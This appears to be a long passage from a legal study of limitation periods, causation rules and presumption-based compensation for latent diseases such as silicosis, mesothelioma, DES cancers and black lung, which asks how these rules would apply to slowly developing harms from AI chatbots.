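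The Court took its starting point for the time limit from a Californian workers' compensation case, in which the judges had held that a worker is injured only when the accumulated effects of a substance "manifest themselves". The Court also held that silicosis was an injury under the Act. It accepted that Congress had been thinking mainly of accidents, but found that nothing in the wording excluded disease.

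The opinion refers both to when the effects appeared and to when Urie should have known about them. In his case the two dates were weeks apart, so the Court did not have to choose. Three years later, in *Stanford James v. Pennsylvania Railroad Company* (1952), the main question was when another railroad worker should have known he had silicosis. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit approved of leaving that question to the jury. This is the usual American form of the discovery rule. It helps people with hidden diseases, but neither side can be sure in advance which date a jury will choose.

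### Claims that expired before anyone could bring them

English law at first took the opposite approach. The claimants in *Cartledge v E. Jopling & Sons Ltd* (1963), a House of Lords case, were Sunderland steel dressers or their widows. The men had ground and blasted sand off steel castings, and until 1950 their employer illegally failed to ventilate the works properly. By October 1950 all of the men had pneumoconiosis, the family of dust diseases that includes silicosis, and most had no reason to suspect it. The claimants sued in October 1956, when the time limit for their claims was six years. The employer's breaches after 1950 were too minor to have contributed much to the disease.

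The judges were plainly unhappy to dismiss the claims. Lord Reid held that a cause of action accrues as soon as the wrong has caused more than negligible injury, even if the victim cannot discover it. He called this unreasonable and said he would have adopted a discovery rule if judge-made law had governed the question. But the Limitation Act 1939 delayed the start of the time limit in cases of fraud or mistake until the claimant could have discovered the fraud or mistake. Since Parliament had made only those exceptions, he thought the courts could not add one for hidden disease. The American statute in Urie's case referred only to accrual, which left the judges there more freedom.

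Lord Reid described evidence that dust can do substantial damage long before any known test detects it, and that early X-rays are hard to read. Even a man whose doctors X-rayed him regularly could therefore lose most or all of the three-year period before he was able to sue. Lord Reid compared this with a case in which the injury occurred seven years after the defendant's negligence. That claimant was in time because the damage itself had come late. He saw little practical difference between damage that occurs late and damage that people can only discover late.

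A government committee under Mr Justice Edmund Davies had already studied the problem, and a bill based on its report reached the House of Lords that July. Hansard's *HL Deb 08 July 1963 vol 251 cc1267-86* (1963), the official record of the debate, records how the peer who presented the bill explained the committee's conclusions. The committee decided against a list of qualifying diseases and against a maximum period, because it could find no period that suited every case. It proposed that a late claimant should have twelve months from the date when she could reasonably have discovered the injury and its cause. She would first need a judge's permission to sue, to keep out speculative claims. The committee firmly opposed giving courts a general discretion to allow late claims, because it thought the law should be certain. Parliament accepted most of this in 1963 but later gave the courts that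 discretion.

### What a claimant has to know

The current rules are in the *Limitation Act 1980*, in a group of sections headed *Actions in respect of wrongs causing personal injuries or death etc*. Under section 11, a person has three years from the date the cause of action accrued or from her "date of knowledge", whichever is later. Section 14 defines the date of knowledge as the day she first knew all of these facts:

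- that the injury was significant, meaning serious enough to justify suing a defendant who admitted liability and could pay;
- that the injury was attributable, at least in part, to the act or omission she complains of;
- who the defendant is, and, if someone else committed the act, who that was and why the defendant should answer for it.

The time limit can start even if the claimant does not know that the conduct was unlawful, so someone who knows the facts but has never heard of negligence gets no extra time. The law also treats her as knowing whatever she could reasonably have found out, including with help from an expert it was reasonable to consult. If she consults one who misses the cause, that does not count against her.

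Section 33 lets the court set the three-year limit aside if that would be fair. The court must consider, among other things, the reasons for the delay, how much the evidence has weakened, how the defendant behaved and how promptly the claimant acted once she knew the facts. Section 32 stops time from running while a defendant deliberately conceals a relevant fact. An AI company that hid internal research on harm to its users could therefore lose much of the time limit's protection.

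These rules apply to personal injury, which the Act defines to include any impairment of a person's mental condition. The radiologist could argue that this covers her loss of skill. That would help her, because the rules for financial loss are harsher. A negligence claim for financial loss expires six years after the damage, or three years after the claimant could have known of it if that is later, but never more than fifteen years after the negligent act. A claim for breach of contract usually expires six years after the breach, even if nobody could have known of it. A contract claim against her employer otherwise looks like the radiologist's best option, but it could give her the least time. The Law Commission (2001), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, criticized starting dates that ignore what the claimant knew because they can be unfair.

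### The case for a final deadline

Under a pure discovery rule, a company can never be certain that it won't be sued over old conduct. Forty years after the exposure, the foreman who ordered the sand may be dead and the locomotives scrapped. An insurer that sold a policy in 1970 could not have priced a disease that doctors would first diagnose in 2010. In a 2006 case cited by the New Law Journal, Lord Nicholls described limitation law as a balance between giving claimants the maximum opportunity to sue and sparing defendants from stale claims. A long-stop resolves that balance in the defendant's favour by barring claims after a fixed date.

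English law has a strict long-stop for defective products. If a claimant relies on the rules that make producers liable without proof of negligence, section 11A ends her claim ten years after the producer supplied the product, even if she has not yet been injured. The court cannot extend the period, and neither disability nor deliberate concealment by the producer stops it from running. She can still sue in negligence, which has no long-stop for personal injury, but she then has to prove that the producer was careless. European law now uses periods of 10 and 25 years, which a later section covers.

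The lost-evidence argument for a long-stop is weaker than it looks. The claimant normally has the burden of proof, so missing records usually hurt her first, and a judge can weigh the loss of evidence case by case, as section 33 already requires. The argument is stronger if the law presumes a defect, because the company then needs the old records to defend itself. The insurance argument is better, because insurers need to close their books eventually and a fixed date helps them set a price. But a long-stop leaves the loss with the injured person, who was even less able than the company to insure against it.

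Long-stops also treat harms differently depending on how slowly they develop. If two products do equal damage, one after five years and the other after thirty, a ten-year long-stop leaves the first producer liable and protects the second, though nothing about the second producer's conduct justifies the difference.

### The European Court of Human Rights and the Swiss long-stop

Switzerland's ten-year long-stop ran from the harmful conduct. Hans Moor worked with asbestos until 1978, so his right to sue ended in 1988 at the latest, sixteen years before doctors diagnosed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated his family's right of access to a court. It held that if science shows a person could not have known she was ill, a court must take that into account when it calculates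 the time limit. In 2015, Swiss courts let the family pursue the claim, according to the Council of Europe's *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland*.

The Swiss government had proposed a thirty-year long-stop shortly before that judgment. In 2018 parliament settled on twenty years for death and bodily injury, still counted from the end of the harmful conduct. The change took effect in 2020 and did not revive expired claims. A private foundation began paying asbestos victims in 2017, on condition that they gave up their claims in court.

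The European Court of Human Rights examined this response in *Jann-Zwicker and Jann v. Switzerland* (2024). As a boy, Marcel Jann lived beside an asbestos factory and played on its panels and pipes. He moved away in 1972, fell ill in 2004 and died in 2006. His widow and son sued in 2009, and the Swiss courts held that the claim had expired in 1982. The government argued that any long-stop will sometimes end a claim before the victim knows of it, that thirty-seven years was a very long time, and that the family could have applied to the foundation.

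The Court again found a violation. Mesothelioma can appear fifteen to forty-five years after exposure, or even later, so a ten-year limit counted from the exposure would always defeat such claims, and a twenty-year limit would probably defeat them very often. The foundation did not remedy this, because applicants had no right to payment and could not appeal to a court. The Court declined to say how long a long-stop must be. It held that a long-stop must be judged by the result of applying it, which also depends on when the period starts and whether anything suspends it.

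Defendants have had less success with the same human rights argument. In *Sanofi Pasteur v. France* (2020), a company complained that French time limits left it without legal certainty. The Court accepted that a country may give more weight to an injured person's access to a court. Under these rulings, a state does not need an effective long-stop for bodily injury, and a state that has one cannot always enforce it.

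Swissinfo's *Top Swiss court approves appeal against asbestos ruling* reports that the Swiss Federal Court reopened the Jann family's case and sent it back to the cantonal court in Glarus. That court must still decide whether the family also missed a separate one-year limit, which started when they learned of the harm.

To see the differences, suppose a man uses a chatbot from 2027 to 2037, and it does him more than negligible harm in 2037. No doctor could detect the harm or its cause until 2060, when the man learns of both.

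| Rule | Time starts | Last year to sue |
|---|---|---|
| *Urie*, three years | Discovery, 2060 | 2063 |
| *Cartledge*, with a three-year limit | Real damage, 2037 | 2040 |
| English negligence law now | Knowledge, 2060 | 2063, or later if the court allows |
| English product liability without proof of negligence | Last supply, 2037 | 2047 |
| Swiss long-stop before 2020 | End of the harmful conduct, 2037 | 2047 |
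| Swiss long-stop since 2020 | End of the harmful conduct, 2037 | 2057 |

Four of the six rules end his claim before he could know he had one. He could invoke the European Court of Human Rights' rulings against Switzerland's long-stop time limits, but the Court tied its 2024 decision to the "exceptional circumstances" of asbestos victims. Widmer Lüchinger (2025), in *Forever Chemicals and Tort Law*, argues that the decision must extend to other diseases with a particularly long latency. She is less sure that it covers people who know they are ill but cannot yet prove why. Someone harmed by AI is more likely to be in that position, because no known illness indicates AI as its cause the way mesothelioma indicates asbestos.

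### Which day the injury occurred

A man talks to a chatbot every night for six years and slowly becomes depressed. No court could name the day the chatbot injured him, but under a discovery rule it mostly doesn't have to. The court instead has to decide when he knew enough for the time limit to start.

That date may be earlier than he expects. Under section 14, an injury is significant if it would be worth suing a defendant who admits liability and can pay, so even a fairly mild illness qualifies. If he had a few bad months in the second year and blamed the chatbot, his three years may have started then. The severe depression in the sixth year may not restart the period, because English law generally treats later harm from the same wrong as part of one claim. Swiss law is more favorable to him on this point. Widmer Lüchinger explains that the Swiss period based on knowledge does not begin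 while the loss is still developing, although the long-stop continues to run.

If courts recognize harm earlier, the time limit for suing can also start earlier. In 2023 the Swedish Supreme Court held that people with very high levels of PFAS in their blood had suffered bodily harm, although they had no symptoms. The House of Lords had refused to treat symptomless asbestos scars the same way. If a court accepted a change in brain activity as an injury from AI, users could sue before they became ill, but a defendant could argue that the time limit had started with the brain scan. Widmer Lüchinger thinks that a right to sue over an increased risk should not start the time limit for the disease itself, which seems the only fair answer.

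### Whether news reports start the clock

Millions of people have read that AI may weaken memory or worsen loneliness. A defendant could argue that they were on notice from the day they read it. In Jann's case, a Swiss court reasoned that any duty to warn him would have ended when the public learned of the dangers of asbestos in the 1980s. His family replied that nobody then knew the danger of living near a factory, as opposed to working in one. An AI user could reply similarly. A radiologist learns very little about her own skill from an article about students who wrote essays with a chatbot, especially while the studies of doctors disagree. News reports should matter more once she has noticed a problem, because a reasonable person might then ask a doctor about it. American courts are starting to face similar questions in lawsuits over social media.

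In 2012 the UK Supreme Court applied section 14 to former servicemen who blamed their illnesses on British nuclear tests in the 1950s. By four votes to three, it held that a claimant has knowledge once he reasonably believes in the link with enough confidence to start preparing a claim, even if he cannot yet prove it. Most of the men had held that belief for too long. Applied to AI, this rule could bar claims from the users who suspected harm first, because their three years could end before anyone had done the studies they needed, while users who dismissed reports of harm might still be in time. The rule stops people from waiting indefinitely for better evidence, but for slow harms it requires them to sue before they have much chance of winning. Section 33 could help, and a company could also agree not to rely on the time limit while research continues.

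### Whether continued use renews the period

In *Urie*, the Supreme Court treated thirty years of inhaling dust as one injury. Under the old English rule, as the Court of Appeal described it in *Smith v Central Asbestos Company Ltd*, men who had inhaled asbestos for more than ten years could claim only for damage from the last three years, although most of the damage was older. In 2019, the Swiss Federal Court held that the long-stop period started only at the last exposure if exposure was uninterrupted, the employer took no adequate protective measures, and doctors could not tell when the disease began.

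That approach would suit the few AI users who had used one unchanged product throughout. The radiologist's hospital bought from three vendors, and each could say that its conduct ended with its contract. A company might also argue that an update with new safeguards was a protective measure that ended the earlier exposure. That might be hard to prove. Widmer Lüchinger describes a German case about land polluted by contaminated compost, in which the long-stop defence failed because the company could not show which of its acts had caused which losses before the cut-off date.

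A user who already knows of the harm has three years from when she learned of it, even if she keeps using the product. Continued use gives her at most a claim for the harm it adds, and the company will say that she brought that harm on herself.

### When the harm affects the ability to notice it

A slow decline in judgment, or a delusion that a chatbot encourages, might keep a person from noticing the harm, whereas a person with silicosis can still tell that he is short of breath. In English law, section 28 gives extra time to people who lack the mental capacity to conduct a lawsuit, but only if they lacked it when the cause of action accrued. A man whose chatbot use gradually leads to psychosis probably suffered some real injury while he still had capacity, so section 28 would not protect him. The court could consider his later incapacity only as one factor under section 33. The radiologist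 would not qualify at all, since someone whose judgment about scans has worsened can still instruct a lawyer.

Both would therefore depend on what the law expects a reasonable person to find out. In *Adams v Bracknell Forest Borough Council* (2004), a man who had left school more than a decade earlier sued over its failure to deal with his dyslexia. The House of Lords dismissed the claim, holding that a reasonable person with his difficulties would have sought advice years earlier. But Lord Hoffmann accepted that a court must take account of an injury that would itself discourage a reasonable person from seeking advice. A man who believed that his chatbot was his only friend could rely on that point. He would need a psychiatrist to explain what he was capable of noticing several years earlier, and his old conversations with the chatbot might be the best evidence of it.

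## Asbestos and DES: who is liable when the source cannot be identified

Tom Urie breathed dust from one railroad's sand for thirty years, so the source of the dust that scarred his lungs was clear. Most people who fell ill from asbestos had handled many companies' products or worked for several employers. The daughters of women who took DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, could not find out which of several hundred companies had made their mothers' pills. Under the but-for test, people in both groups could lose against every defendant, even when asbestos or DES had clearly made them ill. Courts relaxed the test for these two groups but have mostly refused to do so for anyone else.

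### What asbestos makers should have known

Clarence Borel fitted asbestos insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when he was disabled by asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos fibres. He had known the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". In 1970 surgeons removed one of his lungs, and doctors found he also had mesothelioma. He died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a jury's verdict against the insulation's manufacturers.

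The companies were at fault for failing to warn Borel. The court expected a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know, and doctors had published cases of asbestosis since 1924. ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp*, a summary of the ruling, adds that the companies had not tested their products for harmful effects. Some of the published research was falsely reassuring. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A three-year study that finds no loss of skill among AI users could mislead people in the same way.

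The companies also disputed causation. Borel had used all their products, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that it was impossible in practice to determine which exposure had made him ill. But each exposure can add to the damage from asbestosis, so the jury could infer that every defendant had caused some of it. The court held the companies jointly and severally liable, which means that a claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. Many asbestos makers eventually went bankrupt, and a later section describes the trusts that replaced them.

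### One cancer and several employers

English courts had reasoned similarly since 1956, when the House of Lords ruled for a man who had inhaled silica dust at work, only some of it through his employer's fault. He won because that part of the dust had made a material contribution to his disease. American courts use a comparable test, which asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. A later section covers jurors' findings against Meta and YouTube under that test.

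Mesothelioma does not fit this reasoning because further exposure does not make the disease worse. More asbestos makes the cancer more likely, but one fibre may be enough to start it. A man who breathed asbestos at two workplaces may therefore have developed the cancer entirely because of one of them. If both are equally likely to be the source, he can't show that either employer probably caused it.

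Three such cases reached the House of Lords together in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). One of the men, Mr Matthews, had breathed asbestos for four years in one company's boilerhouse and for five or six weeks in another's pipe factory, as well as at a firm he could no longer sue. The Court of Appeal had rejected all three claims. The House of Lords allowed them, holding that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk of the disease. The judges took this rule from a 1972 case about a brick worker with dermatitis, whose employer had provided no showers. He could prove that cycling home dirty had added to the risk, but not that washing first would have prevented the dermatitis.

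Lord Bingham admitted that the rule might make an employer pay for a cancer it had not caused, but he thought leaving the victim with nothing would be a greater injustice. Without the rule, he pointed out, an employer could avoid every mesothelioma claim by hiring only men who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere. He limited his decision to cases in which several employers had each broken a duty to protect the worker from a known risk of mesothelioma, the worker had developed it, asbestos at work was the only realistic cause, and scientists could not determine whose asbestos was responsible.

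### Dividing the damages

The decision left open how much each employer had to pay. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords considered the cases of three more men with mesothelioma. Many of their employers had gone out of business, and insolvent companies with insolvent insurers accounted for 83% of one man's exposure. Mr Barker had breathed asbestos while working for two companies, one of them by then insolvent, and while self-employed as a plasterer.

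The House of Lords held that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the employers were liable for creating a risk, since nobody had proved that they caused the cancer, and that the risk, unlike the cancer, could be divided among them. Courts could measure the shares by length of exposure, adjusted for its intensity and the type of asbestos.

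Parliament reversed this result within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for exposing a mesothelioma victim to asbestos is jointly and severally liable for the whole damage. An employer that pays can recover part of the money from other employers, if they still exist.

In a hypothetical case, a man works for employer A for eight years, B for eight and C for four, and breathes equally dusty air throughout. All three employers are at fault. He develops mesothelioma, and his damages are £300,000. A is insolvent and has no insurer.

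| | Share of exposure | Pays under the but-for test | Pays under *Barker* | Pays under the 2006 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (insolvent) | 40% | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| B | 40% | £0 | £120,000 | £200,000 |
| C | 20% | £0 | £60,000 | £100,000 |
| The man receives | | £0 | £180,000 | £300,000 |

The last column assumes that B and C divide the damages in proportion to exposure. If B were insolvent too, C would still pay £60,000 under *Barker*, but £300,000 under the Act. The choice of rule therefore mainly determines who bears the loss when a defendant has disappeared, which happens often with long-latency diseases. The Act seems fairer to the victim, who did nothing wrong, but it can be very hard on a company that played a small part and is still in business.

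The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) shows how small a liable defendant's contribution to the risk can be. Enid Costello worked at a factory from 1966 to 1984 and breathed a little asbestos as she moved around the building. The trial judge found that the asbestos everyone breathes from the outside air gave her a mesothelioma risk of 24 in a million, and that the factory raised it by 18%, to 28.39 in a million. He dismissed the claim because the factory had not doubled her risk. By the usual formula, the probability that the factory's asbestos caused her cancer was about 15%. The Supreme Court still held the company liable, and under the Compensation Act 2006 it owed full damages.

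Lord Phillips questioned the whole line of cases. If exposure measures an employer's share of the risk, it also measures the probability that this employer caused the cancer, so a court could apply the ordinary 50% test to it. In the example above, no employer passes that test and the man gets nothing. If A had been responsible for 60% of his exposure, A would owe him everything and the others nothing. The court kept the special rule for mesothelioma because so much about how asbestos causes it was still unknown. Lord Phillips would accept a doubling of risk as proof of cause in some cases about other diseases, but he called a relative risk just above 2 "a tenuous basis" for such a finding, because the margin is so fine and the data may be unreliable.

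### Paying by market share

DES was never patented, and every company used the same formula. Between 1.5 million and 3 million American women took it during pregnancy. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration ordered companies to stop selling it for use in pregnancy, after studies linked it to a vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. The cancer took at least ten or twelve years to appear, and by then prescriptions had been lost. Pharmacists had usually dispensed whichever brand they had in stock.

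Judith Sindell, who had a malignant bladder tumour that she blamed on DES, sued eleven of the roughly 200 companies that had made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California started from its 1948 decision about two hunters who had carelessly fired towards a third man. One shot hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell who had fired it, so the court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The court could not simply apply that rule to DES, because one of the two hunters must have fired the shot, while the companies Sindell sued might not include the one that made her mother's pills. The court also refused to hold every company liable for the whole industry merely because they had copied one another's tests and marketing.

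In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court created a new rule for DES claims. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each must pay the part of her damages that matches its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. The same court confirmed in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that no company has to cover another's share.

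Suppose a court awards a woman $1 million. X sold 50% of the DES for use in pregnancy, Y sold 25%, Z sold 15%, and small firms that no longer exist sold the remaining 10%. X pays $500,000, Y pays $250,000 and Z pays $150,000, so she receives $900,000. Z has good reason to object, since there is an 85% chance that its DES did not cause her injury. Justice Richardson, who dissented in *Sindell*, thought such a payment abandoned the idea of causation altogether.

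The rule makes more sense over many cases. If 1,000 women have claims of this size, X's pills probably injured about 500 of them, though nobody knows which. By paying half of all 1,000 claims, X pays $500 million, the same amount it would owe if its 500 victims could identify it. This answers most of Richardson's objection, but only if nearly all the women can sue under the same rule. The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa rejected market-share liability, so a company may pay its share in California and nothing in Missouri, which leaves its total payments below the harm it caused.

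In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, faced nearly 500 pending DES cases. It also used market shares, but measured them nationally because trying to work with smaller markets had led to years of litigation in California. It also made the rule stricter for companies. Suppose Y proves that its pills were red, and the woman's mother remembers white ones. Y would pay nothing in California but would still pay $250,000 in New York. The court reasoned that a company like Y was liable for the risk it had created for the public by selling the drug, and that escaping liability because its pills happened to be easy to recognize would be a "windfall".

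Washington State's version of market-share liability favors companies with good sales records. Courts presume that all the companies in a case have equal market shares, but each can prove that its share was smaller. Courts then increase the shares of those that cannot, until the claimant is fully compensated. On a $1 million claim, if Y and Z prove shares of 25% and 15% but X has lost its sales figures, X pays the remaining $600,000.

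### Reopening expired claims

Dividing liability by market share did not help women whose time to sue had run out. Until 1986, New York counted the time limit from exposure, so many DES claims expired before the cancer appeared. According to Lexplug's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*, a summary of the trial court's ruling, Mindy Hymowitz's mother took DES in 1954, and Hymowitz developed a cancerous condition in 1979. Even with the extra time the law allows children, she was too late to sue.

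In 1986 the state legislature introduced a discovery rule for the latent effects of exposure to "any substance". For one year, it also revived expired claims over five substances: DES, asbestos, tungsten carbide, chlordane (a pesticide) and polyvinyl chloride. People expected the revival to lead to about 800 DES cases.

The drug companies argued that the revival was unconstitutional because removing a defendant's protection from an expired claim violates due process, and choosing only five substances denies companies equal protection of the law. The New York Court of Appeals rejected both arguments. The US Supreme Court had held in 1945 that time limits are a matter of legislative policy and give defendants no fundamental right. New York's own cases were somewhat stricter and allowed revival in exceptional circumstances to prevent serious injustice to people who were not at fault. The DES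 claims met that standard because the old rule had ended claims that nobody could have brought in time. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as *Enright v. Eli Lilly & Co*, a later DES case, records. Other states' constitutions can be more restrictive, and in 2020 Utah's supreme court struck down a law that revived expired claims over child sexual abuse.

The companies' objection has some merit on insurance, as does the argument for long-stops. It is weaker on fairness, since no company decided to sell DES in the expectation that its victims would fall ill too late to sue.

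A legislature could revive expired AI claims in the same way, but it would first have to know which harms and products to name. New York acted fifteen years after the FDA's order, when the science was fairly settled and hundreds of women were already suing. The state's discovery rule may also not cover AI, since software is not obviously a "substance". In 1997 New York's highest court did not apply that rule to people whose hands had been damaged by years of typing. Instead, it counted the time limit for suing from their first symptoms or their last use of the keyboard, whichever came earlier. That would be much less generous than the discovery rule to someone whose judgment has declined slowly while she used a chatbot.

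### Why courts have not extended these rules

After the first English decision, Watthey (2003) warned insurers in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd & Others* that the decision's reasoning could spread to any field where scientific opinion is unsettled. It has not spread far, because the judges limited it to cases with features that few other harms share.

The special rule for claimants who cannot prove which defendant caused their harm applies only when the harm came from a single known agent. In a 1988 case, a premature baby went blind after a hospital negligently gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to treat the extra risk from oxygen as proof of cause. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann explained that the special rule applies only if the other possible cause worked in the same way as the defendant's. He gave the example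 of a smoker with lung cancer who had also breathed asbestos. The smoker must still prove that asbestos, rather than smoking, caused his cancer, but he can use the rule if he cannot prove which employer's asbestos did so. In 2016 the Court of Appeal applied the rule this way in a lung cancer case. It made each employer pay only its share, because full liability under the 2006 Act applies only to mesothelioma.

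Asbestos and DES also cause signature diseases, illnesses so closely tied to one cause that a diagnosis almost proves it. Asbestos causes nearly all mesothelioma. The vaginal cancer that DES caused was extremely rare in young women not exposed to the drug before birth. A court could therefore relax the rules for proving which company was responsible, with little risk of compensating people whose illness the product had not caused.

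Market share liability also requires interchangeable products. A company's sales are a fair measure of the harm it did only if everyone's product was equally dangerous. This was true of DES, which the New York Court of Appeals called "a singular case". Asbestos products differ in the type and amount of fibre they contain, and the House of Lords thought market shares obviously could not work for asbestos. Courts have made a few exceptions. Wisconsin, which divides DES damages according to the risk each company created, extended its rule to the pigment in lead paint in 2005.

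### Whether market share liability suits AI

In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that market share liability suits AI well, mainly because a few very large companies dominate the industry, their models use similar methods, and some harms will appear only years after use, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing and some uses of facial recognition. She also sees a moral basis for the rule in industries whose companies learn from one another and follow the same safety standards. The rule would let people sue even when they do not know whose AI harmed them, and would encourage companies to keep track of what they release.

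The concentration of the chatbot industry helps the claimant, who could reach most of the market by suing a handful of companies, whereas some DES complaints named more than 170. Whether companies had reason to keep records would depend on which state's version of market-share liability a court adopted. In California, a company whose records showed that the claimant had never used its product would pay nothing. In New York, it would still be liable, so it would have less reason to keep those records.

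Similar methods do not make AI products interchangeable, however. The two chatbots in the Turkish mathematics experiment ran on the same model, but only one clearly lowered students' exam scores. Products from different companies can differ that much too.

If AI products differ in risk, dividing damages by market share would overcharge the makers of safer ones. Suppose that X's chatbot has 600,000 users and seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of them, while Y's has 400,000 users and harms 4 in 1,000. X harms 600 people and Y harms 1,600, so X would pay 60% of the damages for 27% of the harm. Y would also have too little incentive to improve. If it made its chatbot as safe as X's, it would prevent 1,200 injuries but save only the cost of 480. Wisconsin's approach would avoid this by charging each company for the risk it created. But a court would need a relative risk for each product, and researchers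 do not yet have one even for AI products in general.

A more basic difficulty is that AI has no signature disease. Sindell's lawyers had good evidence that DES caused cancers like those she described, and only needed help identifying the company that made the drug. A man with depression who has used chatbots for years cannot yet show that they contributed to it. If chatbots raised the rate of depression by half, and did so only by adding cases, two thirds of the users with depression would have had it anyway. Market share liability would make the AI companies pay damages to all of these users, including those whom AI had not harmed. A court could correct for this by reducing each award by two thirds, but neither *Sindell* nor *Hymowitz* provides for such a reduction, because the question did not arise.

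Most AI users can identify the company whose product they used. DES makers sold to wholesalers and, as the Supreme Court of California noted, kept no records of who took their pills, but AI companies often deal with users directly. Someone who has paid for a chatbot for six years will have an account, receipts and probably thousands of saved conversations, and her hospital or employer will have contracts for the software it bought. When a claimant can name the maker, even courts that accept market-share liability apply the ordinary liability rules.

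Plaintiffs will still sometimes be unable to identify which company's AI harmed them. People use chatbots without logging in, companies delete old accounts, and app makers may not disclose whose model they use. Lior's proposal is most persuasive for models whose weights anyone can download. Several companies may offer the same model unchanged, and a user might not remember which of them she used. Their products would be interchangeable, at least if none of them had added its own instructions or safeguards. But she would usually know which company had developed the model, and might prefer to sue that one.

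For most people harmed slowly by AI, the asbestos cases are a closer match than DES. A woman who used three chatbots before she became ill can name all three companies but not the chatbot that harmed her. English law might treat the three as one agent if they did harm in the same way, for instance by encouraging the same delusion. Lord Rodger suggested in *Fairchild* that dusts of different substances could count as one agent if they worked in the same way, so differences between the models might not defeat her claim. She would first have to rule out causes that work differently, such as drugs or a family history of psychosis. Most mental health claims would therefore face the same problem as the claim in *Wilsher*, where a baby's blindness had several possible causes.

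The radiologist might do better, because lost skill resembles asbestosis more than mesothelioma. If each year with AI took away a little more of her ability, she could prove causation without the special rule for mesothelioma, by showing that each vendor's software made a material contribution to the loss. Having fewer easy cases to practice on may also have contributed, but an additional cause of the same loss would not defeat her claim. She would still need proof that the vendors were at fault and evidence of lasting decline, which researchers do not have. English courts also tend to divide damages for this kind of gradual harm, so each defendant pays only for the part it caused. One of her three vendors has closed, and she would probably have to bear its part of the loss herself.

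## Miners, nuclear workers and veterans: compensation by presumption

Even after *Sindell*, each woman harmed by DES had to sue and prove that the drug had made her ill. American coal miners instead took their case to Congress, which gave them a presumption. If a miner had worked underground for enough years, officials would treat coal dust as the cause of his lung disease, though the other side could usually try to prove otherwise. Governments have since used presumptions for nuclear workers, veterans and vaccinated children. Because these schemes settle much of the question of cause for a whole group at once, they pay some people whose illness had another cause and refuse others whom the exposure harmed.

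### Black lung

Breathing coal dust for years can cause coal workers' pneumoconiosis, which miners call black lung. Britain recognized the disease by 1943, but American doctors generally did not distinguish it from silicosis until the 1950s, and state compensation schemes did little for miners who had it. In November 1968 an explosion at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. The next February, about 40,000 miners went on strike until the state legislature agreed to compensate miners with black lung, and by the end of 1969 Congress had created a federal scheme. It was the first scheme at any level of American government for victims of a single occupational disease, according to *Legislation Authorized Benefits Without Adequate Evidence Of Black Lung Or Disability* (1982), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

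Under the 1969 Act, if a miner had black lung (pneumoconiosis) after ten or more years in the mines, officials presumed that his work had caused it. But X-rays often missed the disease, and autopsies found more of it. In 1972 Congress added a stronger rule, the 15-year presumption. If a miner has worked underground for at least 15 years and has a totally disabling lung impairment, officials presume that black lung disabled him, even if his X-ray is clear. Congress also made total disability easier to show, so that a miner qualified if he could no longer do mining or comparable work, even if he could do a different kind of job.

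Twenty-two coal companies challenged the scheme and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976). They objected to paying for men who had left the mines before the Act, when the law imposed no such liability. The Court held that Congress could rationally spread the cost to those who had profited from the miners' work, meaning the companies and the buyers of coal. It said it would hesitate to justify the liability as deterrence or blame, because the companies might not have known of the danger or might have relied on the law at the time. The presumptions needed only a "rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed. Congress had heard medical evidence that the disease was noticeably common after ten years of mining, and the Court accepted the rule even though it ignored how much dust each man had breathed.

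A claimant in an ordinary lawsuit has to meet a much higher standard. If Congress had some evidence about people who had used AI for ten years, it could probably presume that this use had caused a radiologist's loss of skill well before she could prove causation to a jury.

*The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023) explains that the last coal company to employ a miner generally pays his benefits. This rule is hard on some last employers, but it avoids the disputes over each company's share of liability that were common in asbestos cases. If the company has closed or will not pay, a trust fund pays instead. The fund's main income is a tax of up to $1.10 on each ton of coal from underground mines and $0.55 on each ton from surface mines.

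The fund has run a deficit for almost its whole existence. Congress forgave $6.4 billion of its debt in 2008, but the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* shows that the fund budgeted $261 million for interest in 2025, about twice what it budgeted for benefits. The department expects to borrow another $4.24 billion for 2027, mostly to repay earlier borrowing. Receipts have fallen because Americans mine less coal. GAO estimates that bankrupt companies have also passed more than $310 million of liability to the fund since 2014. Latency makes such shortfalls likely, because the industry may have shrunk by the time people file claims.

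### Errors in both directions

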